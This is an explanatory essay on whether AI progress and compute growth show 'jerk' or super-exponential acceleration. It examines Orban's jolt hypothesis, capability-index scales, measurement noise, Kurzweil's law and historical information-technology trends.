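# Jerk in AI Progress and the Limits of Super-Exponential Compute Growth

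## What do compute, exponential growth and jerk mean?

Jerk is a term from mechanics for the rate at which acceleration changes. Some writers on AI use the word, or its synonym "jolt", to claim that AI progress is accelerating and that the acceleration is itself increasing. David Orban's hypothesis about "jolting" technologies is one version. These claims are usually based on computing power. AI developers have used far more of it each year, and some people think this increase is also speeding up. Whether they are right depends on which quantity is growing and what counts as acceleration, and careless wording about either can make an ordinary trend look extraordinary.

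### Compute

In AI, "compute" is short for computational resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, uses the word for the chips, software and infrastructure that developers need to build and run AI systems. People also use it for a processor's speed or for the chips themselves.

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication or one addition. FLOP measure an amount of work, as kilometres measure distance, while FLOP per second measure speed, as kilometres per hour do. The notation is easy to confuse because many texts write the speed as "FLOPS" and the plural of the amount as "FLOPs". *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, recommends plain "FLOP" for the amount. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which models competition between states over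 AI, gives the conversion between speed and amount: a machine that performs one petaFLOP (10¹⁵ operations) per second for a day does 86,400 petaFLOP of work, because a day has 86,400 seconds.

The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. One chip running at a steady petaFLOP per second would take about 3,200 years to do that much computation. A hundred thousand such chips working perfectly in parallel would take less than twelve days. Actual runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

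Developers want more compute because it lets them train larger models on more data, and such models do better across a wide range of tasks. After training, extra compute can improve the answers of a "reasoning" system, which uses it to work through intermediate steps before answering. Research also needs compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute.

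Better data and better algorithms, which can reach the same performance with less compute, also drive progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that measures the field, ranks scale first among the causes. Company budgets fit that ranking. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that chips and the computing time to run them make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies that have published a breakdown. Leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get.

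### Four quantities

A statement that "AI compute" grows so many times a year can refer to at least four things.

Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. A developer can raise it by running more chips, running them for longer, or switching to faster ones. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, or about 10,000 in total.

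The compute stock is the combined speed of all AI chips installed at a given time. Different chips are usually added up in H100-equivalents, a unit named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic (a low-precision number format that works well for AI) by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on that measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

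That total is less precise than it looks. It is based on the chips' specified speeds, and chips in real use fall short of those by varying amounts. Epoch AI also counts chips on delivery, before some of them are running in a data centre, and does not subtract retired chips. Leaving retired chips in the count probably matters little for now, because growth has been so fast that chips shipped in the last two years make up a large majority of the stock, however long the older ones last.

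Compute additions are the combined speed of the chips sold in a given period. The stock keeps growing even when additions fall, so the two can grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, while quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Part of the gap arises because the longer period includes a surge of buying in 2023. If additions kept growing at exactly 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth rate would fall towards 2.5 as well, because older chips would make up less and less of the total.

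Spending on compute is an amount of money, and money is a poor guide to the other quantities. Two products from the same quarter show how poor. In early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia sold about 139,000 of its H20 chips, a model for the Chinese market, for $1.7 billion. In H100-equivalents they came to roughly 21,000. AMD sold about 34,000 of its MI300X chips for $430 million, and those came to 46,000. AMD's buyers got more than twice the computing speed from a quarter of the chips, for about a quarter of the money. (On paper, again.)

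AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, so the same budget buys about half as much compute again each year. Partly because of this, the cost of training frontier models has grown 3.5 times a year, more slowly than the compute used to train them. Growth in compute spending also differs between companies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's is growing 4 times a year and OpenAI's 3 times.

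Training compute has grown faster than the world's stock of chips. This is possible only while developers devote a rising share of those chips to a single training run or keep them running for longer. The leading laboratories have been expanding their compute faster than the world has. Epoch AI expects that they may hold a much larger share of global compute within a few years, and their growth would then depend far more directly on how many chips the world produces.

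### Position, velocity, acceleration, jerk

Suppose a driver starts from rest and presses the accelerator steadily further down. The car's position is its distance from the start. Velocity is the rate at which position changes, acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, and jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. These three rates are the first, second and third derivatives of position with respect to time.

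If the driver held the pedal so that the acceleration stayed the same, jerk would be zero, although the car would keep gaining speed. Because the pedal goes down steadily, the acceleration itself climbs. Let it climb by 0.6 metres per second squared in every second, which is a constant jerk of 0.6 m/s³. After five seconds the acceleration is 3 m/s², the speed is 27 km/h and the car has covered 12.5 metres. After ten seconds the acceleration has doubled to 6 m/s², the speed has quadrupled to 108 km/h, and the distance has grown eightfold to 100 metres. In symbols, with constant jerk *j*:

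acceleration = *jt*, velocity = *jt*²/2, position = *jt*³/6

No real car can keep this up. The engine reaches its maximum power and air resistance builds, so the acceleration shrinks until the car reaches its top speed. During that time, jerk is negative even though the car is still getting faster.

People easily lose track of which derivative is being discussed. While campaigning for a second term as US president, Richard Nixon announced that the rate of increase of inflation was decreasing. If the price level is position, then inflation is velocity, the increase of inflation is acceleration, and Nixon was reporting negative jerk. Prices and inflation could both still keep rising. Claims that AI growth "is slowing" or "is accelerating" likewise need to specify which derivative they mean, and of what quantity. Unlike a car, AI has several quantities that could serve as its position, and the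 answer can depend on which one is chosen.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Compute grows by multiplication, so a relative measure suits it better than metres per second do. The relative growth rate *g* of a quantity *N* is its growth divided by its current level:

*g* = (d*N*/d*t*) / *N*

When *g* is constant, the quantity grows exponentially, *N* = *N*₀e^(*gt*), with a constant doubling time of ln 2 / *g*, or about 0.693 / *g*. Exponential growth can be slow; for example, savings at 2% interest take about 35 years to double.

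To convert a yearly factor into a doubling time, take its natural logarithm to get *g*, then divide. For compute additions the factor is 2.5, *g* is 0.916 per year, and 0.693 / 0.916 comes to 0.76 years, or about nine months. The rates above convert like this:

| Quantity | Growth per year | *g* per year | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute additions | 2.5× | 0.92 | 9.1 months | 16× |
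| Compute stock | 3.3× | 1.19 | 7.0 months | 36× |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5× | 1.25 | 6.6 months | 43× |
| Training compute of a frontier model | 5× | 1.61 | 5.2 months | 125× |

Doubling times make growth rates look closer together than they are. Compute that grows 2.5 times a year doubles about every nine months and increases about 16-fold over three years. Compute that grows 5 times a year doubles about every five months and increases 125-fold over the same period. Some sources instead give growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Growth of 2.5 times a year is about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and 5 times a year is about 0.7.

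### Straight lines and bends

The four columns compare exponential growth with three other kinds of growth. The linear column increases by 1 each year. The quadratic column lists the square numbers, starting from 1. The exponential column doubles every year. The super-exponential column doubles in the first year, triples in the second, quadruples in the third, and so on. The figures in brackets give the number of doublings since the start.

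| Year | Linear | Quadratic | Exponential | Super-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| 1 | 2 (1.0) | 4 (2.0) | 2 (1) | 2 (1.0) |
| 2 | 3 (1.6) | 9 (3.2) | 4 (2) | 6 (2.6) |
| 3 | 4 (2.0) | 16 (4.0) | 8 (3) | 24 (4.6) |
| 4 | 5 (2.3) | 25 (4.6) | 16 (4) | 120 (6.9) |
| 5 | 6 (2.6) | 36 (5.2) | 32 (5) | 720 (9.5) |
| 6 | 7 (2.8) | 49 (5.6) | 64 (6) | 5,040 (12.3) |

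In this example, quadratic growth stays ahead of exponential growth for five years and falls behind in the sixth. A short record of rapid growth is therefore weak evidence of whether the growth is quadratic or exponential.

A logarithmic chart makes the kind of growth easier to see. Equal distances on its vertical axis stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 16 to 32. The bracketed figures are the heights of the four columns' values on such a chart. The exponential column climbs by exactly one each year, making a straight line with slope *g*. A faster exponential makes a steeper straight line. The linear and quadratic columns climb by less each year, so they bend downward. The super-exponential column climbs by more each year, so it bends upward. Its relative growth rate rises and its doubling time shrinks, from twelve months in the first year to little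 more than four months in the sixth.

The OECD and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrate their scenarios of AI progress with historical analogues, which include an example of each shape. Moore's law is the straight line, with computing power on chips doubling about every two years for five decades. DNA sequencing is the upward bend, with super-exponential improvement between 2000 and 2020 as new sequencing methods displaced old ones. Passenger aircraft speeds rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots.

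A quantity can have positive jerk without bending upward on a logarithmic chart. Exponential growth already has positive velocity, acceleration and jerk. In the exponential column, the yearly gains are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the increases in those gains are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the pattern repeats at every further level. A car with constant positive jerk covers a distance that grows with the cube of time, and that curve bends downward on a logarithmic chart. Positive jerk in the mechanical sense is therefore compatible with a growth rate *g* that is rising, steady or falling, but growth is super-exponential only when *g* is rising.

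That leaves two questions. Does AI progress, by some trustworthy measure, accelerate more strongly than ordinary exponential growth? And can compute sustain that acceleration? Even if training compute only kept growing fivefold each year until 2030, the largest models would use roughly 3,000 times as much as those of 2025. A super-exponential path would need more than that from the same factories, power grids and investors.

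## What does it mean to say that AI progress has jerk?

The most developed answer comes from David Orban, a podcaster and writer on technology who prefers the word "jolt". In the podcast episode *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2019) compared some technologies to a rocket at full thrust. The rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, so its acceleration increases even though the thrust stays the same. In the written version, Orban calls technologies with increasing acceleration both "superexponential" and "jolting".

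A quantity can be jolting, in Orban's sense, while its relative growth rate falls. For example, a rocket that starts from rest, far from any planet and under constant thrust, has positive jerk from the moment of ignition. Yet the relative growth rate of its distance from the starting point falls until the rocket has burned more than four-fifths of its initial mass.

In July 2025 Orban turned the metaphor into a mathematical claim, the Jolting Technologies Hypothesis. Orban writes AI capability as a function of time, *C*(*t*), and calls its third derivative, *C*‴, the jolt, which the hypothesis says is positive. Orban suggests that this is because people take less and less time to act on an idea, and because each round of improvement in AI helps with the next. The model also includes a damping factor, which weakens growth when resources are scarce.

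A raw third derivative is hard to compare between measures, so Orban adds two adjusted versions:

J = *C*‴ / *C*

J_N = *C*‴*C* / (*C*′*C*″)

J is the jolt divided by the level of capability, so it doesn't depend on the unit of capability but still depends on the unit of time. For a capability that doubles every six months, J is 2.66 if time is measured in years and 0.0015 if it is measured in months. J_N is a pure number because the units of time cancel as well.

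Other people use the word without any formula. The blogger Malcolm Pollack, in *Going Vertical*, wrote around New Year 2026 that advances in AI are "adding considerable jerk to the curve". Pollack argues that people tend to extend a rising curve along its tangent, so they underestimate where it will go. This is true, but it applies to any curve that bends upward, including the balance of a savings account. Pollack also repeats a friend's remark that AI has reached "the vertical part of the curve". An exponential has no such part, and the place where it seems to turn vertical depends on the scale of the chart. Posts on Orban's blog *Jolting Technologies* have applied "jolting" to Intel, Nvidia and Elon Musk, and one from early 2020 is based on the growth of AI compute.

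### What a positive jolt proves

Orban's basic test is easy to pass because every growing exponential has positive jerk, even savings at 2% interest. J_N equals 1 for all of them, regardless of growth rate, because the first three derivatives of e^(*kt*) are *k*e^(*kt*), *k*²e^(*kt*) and *k*³e^(*kt*), and the *k*s cancel.

To see what else passes, write the jolt in terms of the relative growth rate *g*, which is *C*′/*C*. Differentiating step by step gives

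*C*′ = *gC*

*C*″ = *g*′*C* + *gC*′ = (*g*² + *g*′)*C*

*C*‴ = (2*gg*′ + *g*″)*C* + (*g*² + *g*′)*gC*

and therefore

*C*‴ / *C* = *g*³ + 3*gg*′ + *g*″

Exponential growth alone produces the term *g*³. The other two terms depend on how *g* changes. If *g* is falling, 3*gg*′ is negative, but the jolt stays positive until the negative terms outweigh *g*³, which is large when growth is fast.

Suppose a capability is doubling every six months, so that *g* is 1.386 per year, and *g* then falls at a steady rate to 1.086 over the following year. The doubling time lengthens from 6 months to about 7.7. Here *g*′ is −0.3 and *g*″ is zero, so at the start of the year

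*C*‴ / *C* = 1.386³ − 3 × 1.386 × 0.3 ≈ 1.4

and at the end

*C*‴ / *C* = 1.086³ − 3 × 1.086 × 0.3 ≈ 0.3

The jolt is positive all year. If *g* kept falling at the same pace, the jolt would turn negative after about seventeen and a half months, when each doubling would take 8.8 months. Someone who checked only the sign of the third derivative would conclude that the technology was "jolting" throughout that period, even though its doubling time grew by nearly half.

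Unlike most people who use the metaphor, Orban acknowledges that a positive jolt does not guarantee shorter doubling times. But in discussing forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work), Orban says a sustained positive jolt would lead to dramatically shorter doubling times than a simple exponential would give. As the example shows, a positive jolt alone cannot support that conclusion.

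### Does the dimensionless version do better?

Every exponential has a J_N of 1, so a natural test for faster-than-exponential growth is whether J_N exceeds 1. This test works up to a point. The slowing example correctly fails it, since its J_N starts at 0.63 and drops to 0.32.

What J_N measures becomes clearer from the ratio *C*″/*C*, the acceleration relative to the level. The derivative of that ratio is

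(*C*‴*C* − *C*″*C*′) / *C*²

which is positive exactly when *C*‴*C* is larger than *C*′*C*″. As long as capability is rising and accelerating, that is the same as J_N being larger than 1. So J_N exceeds 1 exactly when *C*″/*C* is rising.

A rising *C*″/*C* is close to a rising *g*, but one can rise while the other falls, because *C*″/*C* equals *g*² + *g*′ and so also depends on how fast *g* is changing. For example, a growth rate that follows *g* = 1 + 0.2e^(−3*t*) falls from 1.2 per year towards 1.0, steeply at first and then more gently. Doubling times lengthen throughout, from 6.9 months towards 8.3. But the steep early fall holds *C*″/*C* down, and *C*″/*C* rises as the fall slows, so J_N starts at about 1.36 and stays above 1. A growth rate that rises quickly and then levels off can produce the opposite error, with J_N below 1 while doubling times shorten.

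One of the paper's own examples fails even Orban's better test. The paper lists *t*·e^(*kt*) among super-exponential curves, and at first sight it looks like one, since it is an exponential multiplied by something that keeps growing. It does outgrow e^(*kt*) by any factor one cares to name, given enough time. Its relative growth rate, however, is

*g* = *k* + 1/*t*

which falls from the start and settles towards *k*. With *k* = 0.693, the curve doubles in about 4.9 months at the end of year one and in 9.3 months at the end of year five, and its doubling time creeps up towards twelve. J_N comes to (*x*² + 3*x*) / (*x*² + 3*x* + 2), where *x* stands for *kt*, and that is below 1 at every date. An ordinary exponential with even a slightly larger *k* eventually overtakes the curve for good.

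### Three meanings of the metaphor

People who speak of "jerk" or "jolt" in AI may have any of at least three properties in mind.

People who say that AI progress has jerk may mean one of three things. The first is that the level of capability, *C*, has a positive third derivative, which is Orban's formal definition. The second is that capability's growth rate, *g*, is rising, so doubling times shorten. The third is that ln *C* has a positive third derivative. Since *g* is the derivative of ln *C*, on a logarithmic scale *g* is the velocity, *g*′ the acceleration and *g*″ the jerk. Exponential growth has no acceleration or jerk on this scale, and growth that has either is unusual.

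The table applies these tests to five curves, with positive constants and *t* greater than zero. The last curve reaches infinity at a fixed date *T*, so its row applies only before then.

| Curve | Third derivative of the level, *C*‴ | Growth rate, *g* | Third derivative of the logarithm, *g*″ | J_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t*³ | positive | falling | positive | 1/3 |
| e^(*kt*) | positive | constant | zero | 1 |
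| *t*·e^(*kt*) | positive | falling | positive | below 1 |
| e^(*at*²) | positive | rising | zero | above 1 |
| 1/(*T* − *t*) | positive | rising | positive | 3 |

All five have a positive jolt in Orban's sense, so that column does not distinguish them. The jerk of the logarithm can also mislead on its own. It is positive for *t*³ because the growth rate falls steeply at first and then more gently, but the growth rate is still falling. Similarly, a braking car has positive jerk when the driver eases off the brake, although it is still losing speed. Of the simple tests, only a rising *g* identifies super-exponential growth, because super-exponential growth is defined as growth with a rising *g*.

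Orban also moves between these meanings. A few days after the paper appeared, Orban (2025) declared the hypothesis confirmed, based on data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures an AI agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a given probability (usually 50%). Orban reported that the horizon's doubling time had dropped from 7 months to 4, and wrote that this is "EXACTLY what 'jolting' means". A shorter doubling time means a higher *g*. The claim that *g* has risen is stronger and more interesting than the claim that the third derivative is positive, but it isn't the paper's definition.

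The two doubling times also came from different sets of tasks. METR estimated 7 months for software tasks. The 4 months was the median of rougher estimates, ranging from 2.5 to 17 months, for nine other benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) in fields from mathematics to self-driving. A difference between two sets of tasks is not evidence that either trend changed. METR did say that new models such as OpenAI's o3 were above the old trend on its own tasks, which suggested a doubling time under 7 months. That statement supports Orban's claim better than the comparison does.

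If the drop had been real, it would have raised *g* from 1.19 to 2.08 per year, but only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI improving AI, sets a stricter condition for a software-driven "explosion": AI progress must eventually keep raising the growth rate at a sustained proportional pace. A temporary rise doesn't qualify, and neither does a growth rate that settles at a new constant. On a logarithmic scale, a single rise in the growth rate is a period of acceleration that starts and then stops, so it produces positive jerk followed by an equal amount of negative jerk.

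Recent arguments do describe something close to sustained jerk of the logarithm, though under another name. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capability at the company had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. It measured this by the slope of an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general capability that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. A doubled slope is acceleration. In response, Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) considers what would follow if the acceleration compounds, so that the slope keeps rising by larger and larger amounts. On such an index, that is positive jerk in the full mechanical sense, and Cotra's naive extrapolation from it reaches superintelligence within a year.

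### Capability has no natural scale

All of these definitions assume a number for capability, and a good deal depends on how that number is obtained. Capability has no agreed zero or unit, unlike distance and compute. Because compute has both, one can at least ask precisely whether FLOP are growing super-exponentially.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. A single benchmark is of little use for long trends, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. They therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by assuming that each score follows an S-shaped curve:

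score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. The fitting procedure finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduce the scores. The procedure doesn't use dates, yet the best models' estimated capability rose roughly linearly over time, at about 0.55 units a year.

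Ho and colleagues also compared their scale with METR's time horizon and found a close fit:

time horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

So a straight line on the index is an exponential in time horizon. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above the original GPT-4 on the index, which the formula converts to a time horizon about 48 times as long. Steady progress of 0.55 units a year has no acceleration or jolt on the index, but the corresponding time horizons grow about 7.6-fold each year and have a large positive jolt. Orban's test therefore gives opposite results for the same models, depending on the scale.

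This problem is general, because any smoothly rising measure of capability can be rescaled into a straight line or into the cube of time, which has constant positive jerk. Both rescalings keep the models in the same order. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of METR's time horizon before looking for acceleration. An exponential curve on its chart therefore means that the horizon itself grows double-exponentially, a far more demanding standard than Orban's.

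Even moving an index's zero can turn exponential growth into super-exponential growth. The doubling sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 is a pure exponential. Setting the zero 10 units lower adds 10 to every number, giving 11, 12, 14, 18, 26, 42, and the yearly growth rate now rises from 9% to 17%, 29%, 44% and 62%. Ho and colleagues point out that their model fits equally well if one adds any constant to all capabilities and difficulties, so they set the zero by convention at the difficulty of a test called WinoGrande. Orban's J and J_N both contain the level *C*, so their values are also arbitrary on an index with an arbitrary zero.

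Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no better scale exists. A claim about speed needs an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, just as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. In the ECI, the assumed S-curve determines the intervals. When α is 1, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves can fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. Lewis thinks the choice of curve would leave the broad picture much the same, but worries more about the assumption that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from a shift and a stretch. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

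New benchmarks could also make steady progress look like a speed-up if they exaggerate differences between models that older benchmarks blurred. Researchers design benchmarks to separate the models current at the time, and Lewis estimates that those released since 2024 separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones. Lewis calls the case for this explanation far from conclusive.

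Time horizons look more promising because minutes have a true zero and a fixed unit, but capability may not be proportional to minutes. Lewis gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, which had one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, this single update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5, which almost nobody believes. On a logarithmic scale, the update was 1.3 doublings, which sounds more reasonable.

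Lewis suggests a reason why the logarithm of task time might measure capability better than time itself. The time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them, so each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time by the same factor. The exponential in METR's chart would then partly reflect how long people take over hard tasks. But Lewis allows that time may be the right measure of capability, in which case the exponential should stand. The measurements don't settle which scale is right, so anyone making a claim about jerk has to choose one.

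### Third derivatives magnify noise

Agreement on a scale would leave a more mundane difficulty. Nobody observes a third derivative directly. The simplest way to estimate one is to take four readings at equal intervals *h* and compute

[*C*(*t* + 3*h*) − 3*C*(*t* + 2*h*) + 3*C*(*t* + *h*) − *C*(*t*)] / *h*³

If each reading has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the variances add, weighted by the squares of the coefficients, which sum to 1 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 20. The estimate of the jolt therefore has a standard deviation of √20·σ/*h*³, or about 36σ for half-yearly readings, where *h*³ is 0.125. The same calculation gives 2.8σ for velocity and 9.8σ for acceleration.

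An index that rises steadily from 10 to 11, 12 and 13 in half-yearly steps has a velocity of 2 units a year and no acceleration or jerk. If an error of 0.2 lowers the third reading to 11.8, the formula gives a jerk of 4.8 units per year cubed. The same error in the second reading instead would give a jerk of −4.8.

Measuring more often increases the error, to about 286σ with quarterly readings, because *h*³ shrinks so fast. Yearly readings reduce it to about 4.5σ, but four of them take three years to collect, and in AI both the models and the benchmarks can change greatly in that time. Fitting a smooth curve through many points also reduces the noise, but it requires assuming the curve's shape, which is what is in dispute.

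Most of the technical work in Orban's paper is a Monte Carlo study of the noise problem. The study generates many artificial growth records, adds random noise and counts how often a detection method gets the right answer. At low, medium and high noise, the method found 95%, 92% and 85% of the jolts and raised false alarms in 5%, 8% and 15% of the records without one.

Those figures are respectable, but the chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common real jolts are. If one in ten records contained a jolt, the method would detect 85 of the 100 real jolts in a thousand high-noise records and wrongly flag 135 of the other 900 records, so 39% of its alarms would be correct. Even a perfect detector would identify only a positive third derivative, so the limits of that definition would still apply.

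The simulations also don't show whether AI is actually jolting. Orban tested no real capability measurements, and writes that empirical validation has to wait for suitable data. *Research & Code Repository* describes one component, named after the AI agent benchmark AgentBench, as an application of jolt detection to "AI agent capabilities data", but in the paper that analysis runs on simulated data. Orban declared the hypothesis confirmed in mid-July 2025, days after the paper had left it untested.

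Results on an easier problem suggest that testing for jerk would be hard. Ho and colleagues tried to detect a single doubling in the speed of progress, which requires estimating two slopes but no third derivative. In simulations with moderate noise, their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But in simulated data with no change, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

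Jerk is also hard to detect in real data, even with access to a company's internal results. Ben Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. Showing sustained jerk on that index would require at least two such changes of pace, measured well enough to tell that the later one was larger.

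## Why do some say that computing power grows faster than exponentially?

Computing power does not have the problem of scale that makes capability so hard to measure, and records of it go back more than a century. The belief that its growth rate keeps rising is much older than the current AI boom, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil did the most to spread it.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

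In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per inflation-adjusted $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers on a logarithmic chart. He expected a straight line but found an upward bend. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

The machines on the chart used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. According to Kurzweil, each technology improves along an S-curve that eventually flattens, but by then engineers have moved to the next technology. Moore's law is the fifth of these curves, and he expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

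Kurzweil explains the bend by feedback. Let *V* be computing speed per dollar and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and people add to the knowledge at a rate proportional to the speed of the computers they work with:

*V* = *c*₁*W*, d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

The relative growth rate of *W* is then *c*₁*c*₂, a constant, so the feedback alone gives an ordinary exponential. To get more, Kurzweil brings in spending on computers, *N*:

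d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*

Now the growth rate is *c*₁*c*₂*N*. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, and the result is "double exponential" growth. (The solution Kurzweil printed contains a slip. It simplifies to the form e^(*at*²), whose growth rate rises only in a straight line. The equations themselves do lead to a double exponential.)

The model makes the strong assumption that doubling the world's spending on computers doubles the percentage by which they improve each year, with no diminishing returns. Without that link, exponentially rising budgets don't make computing power grow faster than exponentially. In a contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil noted that chips were doubling in power each year at the same cost while the number of chips was also growing exponentially. But the product of two exponentials is a steeper exponential. If performance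 per dollar and spending both double every year, total computing power quadruples every year, which is still a constant growth rate.

Kurzweil's bend is also gentler than its reputation. The formula Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century data is

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

so the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century and takes about 57 years to double. The doubling time comes out at 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000. Over a single decade the growth rate rises by about 13%, which would be very hard to see in noisy data. Kurzweil's more famous claim, that the rate of progress doubles every decade, isn't super-exponential at all. Anything whose speed doubles every ten years is an ordinary exponential with a ten-year doubling time.

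Kurzweil's formula has overestimated progress in the quarter-century since he proposed it. It implies a doubling time of about eleven months in the mid-2020s, but AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which is a doubling time of 21 months. Kurzweil also forecast that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, an estimate of the human brain's capacity. At the early-2024 price of AMD's MI300X chips, $1,000 bought about a tenth of an H100-equivalent, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. After adjusting for inflation, that is about a fiftieth of what he forecast.

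### Six records from the age of punch cards

One person's choice of 49 machines is weak evidence for a law. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea statistically on six series that Koh and Magee had compiled in 2006: data storage per unit of volume and per dollar, the bandwidth of cables and its cost over distance, and calculations per second in total and per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. Each series includes only record-breaking performances, so it tracks the best available technology.

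Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines on a logarithmic scale, which assumes constant growth rates. Their method also treats each data point's distance from the line as independent of its neighbours'. Real records don't behave like that, because a technology that is ahead of its trend one year is usually still ahead the next, and a run of such points can look like a bend or conceal one. Nagy and colleagues allowed for correlated errors and replaced the straight line with a flexible family of curves:

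*y*(*t*) = (1 + *λ*(*α* + *βt*))^(1/*λ*)

As *λ* approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential. Growth is slower than exponential when *λ* is positive and faster when it is negative. The doubling time, calculated from the growth rate at each moment, changes by *λ* ln 2 every year, so it falls linearly to zero when *λ* is negative. For example, a doubling time of three years that shortens by a week each year reaches zero after about 156 years. The curve goes to infinity at that date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity, so no real quantity can follow it that far.

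In all six series, *λ* was negative and statistically significant, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the simple exponential. They then tried two other curves that speed up: Kurzweil's double exponential, and two ordinary exponentials joined at a breakpoint whose date the fitting procedure chose. They compared them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

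| Curve | Growth rate | Parameters | Result in the six series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | constant | 4 | rejected in all six |
| Power function (negative *λ*) | rises to infinity at a fixed date | 5 | beats the simple exponential in all six |
| Two-piece exponential | changes once, from one constant to another | 6 | beats the simple exponential in all six, and scores better than the power function in five |
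| Double exponential | rises exponentially, never infinite | 5 | scores worse than the power function in four |

A century of data on six technologies was enough to rule out a constant growth rate, but the differences between the three accelerating curves were too small to choose among them. The data therefore could not show whether the growth rate rose once and then held steady, as in the two-piece curve, or kept rising, as in the other two.

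Nagy and colleagues drew no conclusions from the timing of their estimated singularities because the dates were so uncertain. If the power function is right, it must break down before its singularity. They suggested that physical limits might cause the break, or that the cost of chip factories might cause it sooner, since one estimate had that cost doubling every three years. They also warned that curves fitted to past data may predict the future badly. The two-piece curve has a weakness too, because anyone who allows one change of trend has no grounds for ruling out another.

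They suggested, as a possible cause, that each record may have to wait until engineers have met many separate requirements, so the slowest one sets the date. With some further assumptions about cost, the statistics of such waiting times produce the same family of curves. But these statistics allow *λ* to be positive, zero or negative, so the mechanism is consistent with acceleration but doesn't predict it.

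Later data on related measures gave the idea less support. In MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber added newer processors to Koh and Magee's series on computing speed per dollar and found that growth was still roughly exponential. Other trends had slowed. Processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004. The capacity of DRAM chips, the main working memory of computers, had a doubling time of 18 months for two decades. The doubling time rose to two years from 1998 and to four years between 2006 and 2010.

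### Training compute takes off

The argument reached AI with OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), which reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Its main chart shows that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Doubling every two years, as under Moore's law, would have given about a 7-fold increase over the same period.

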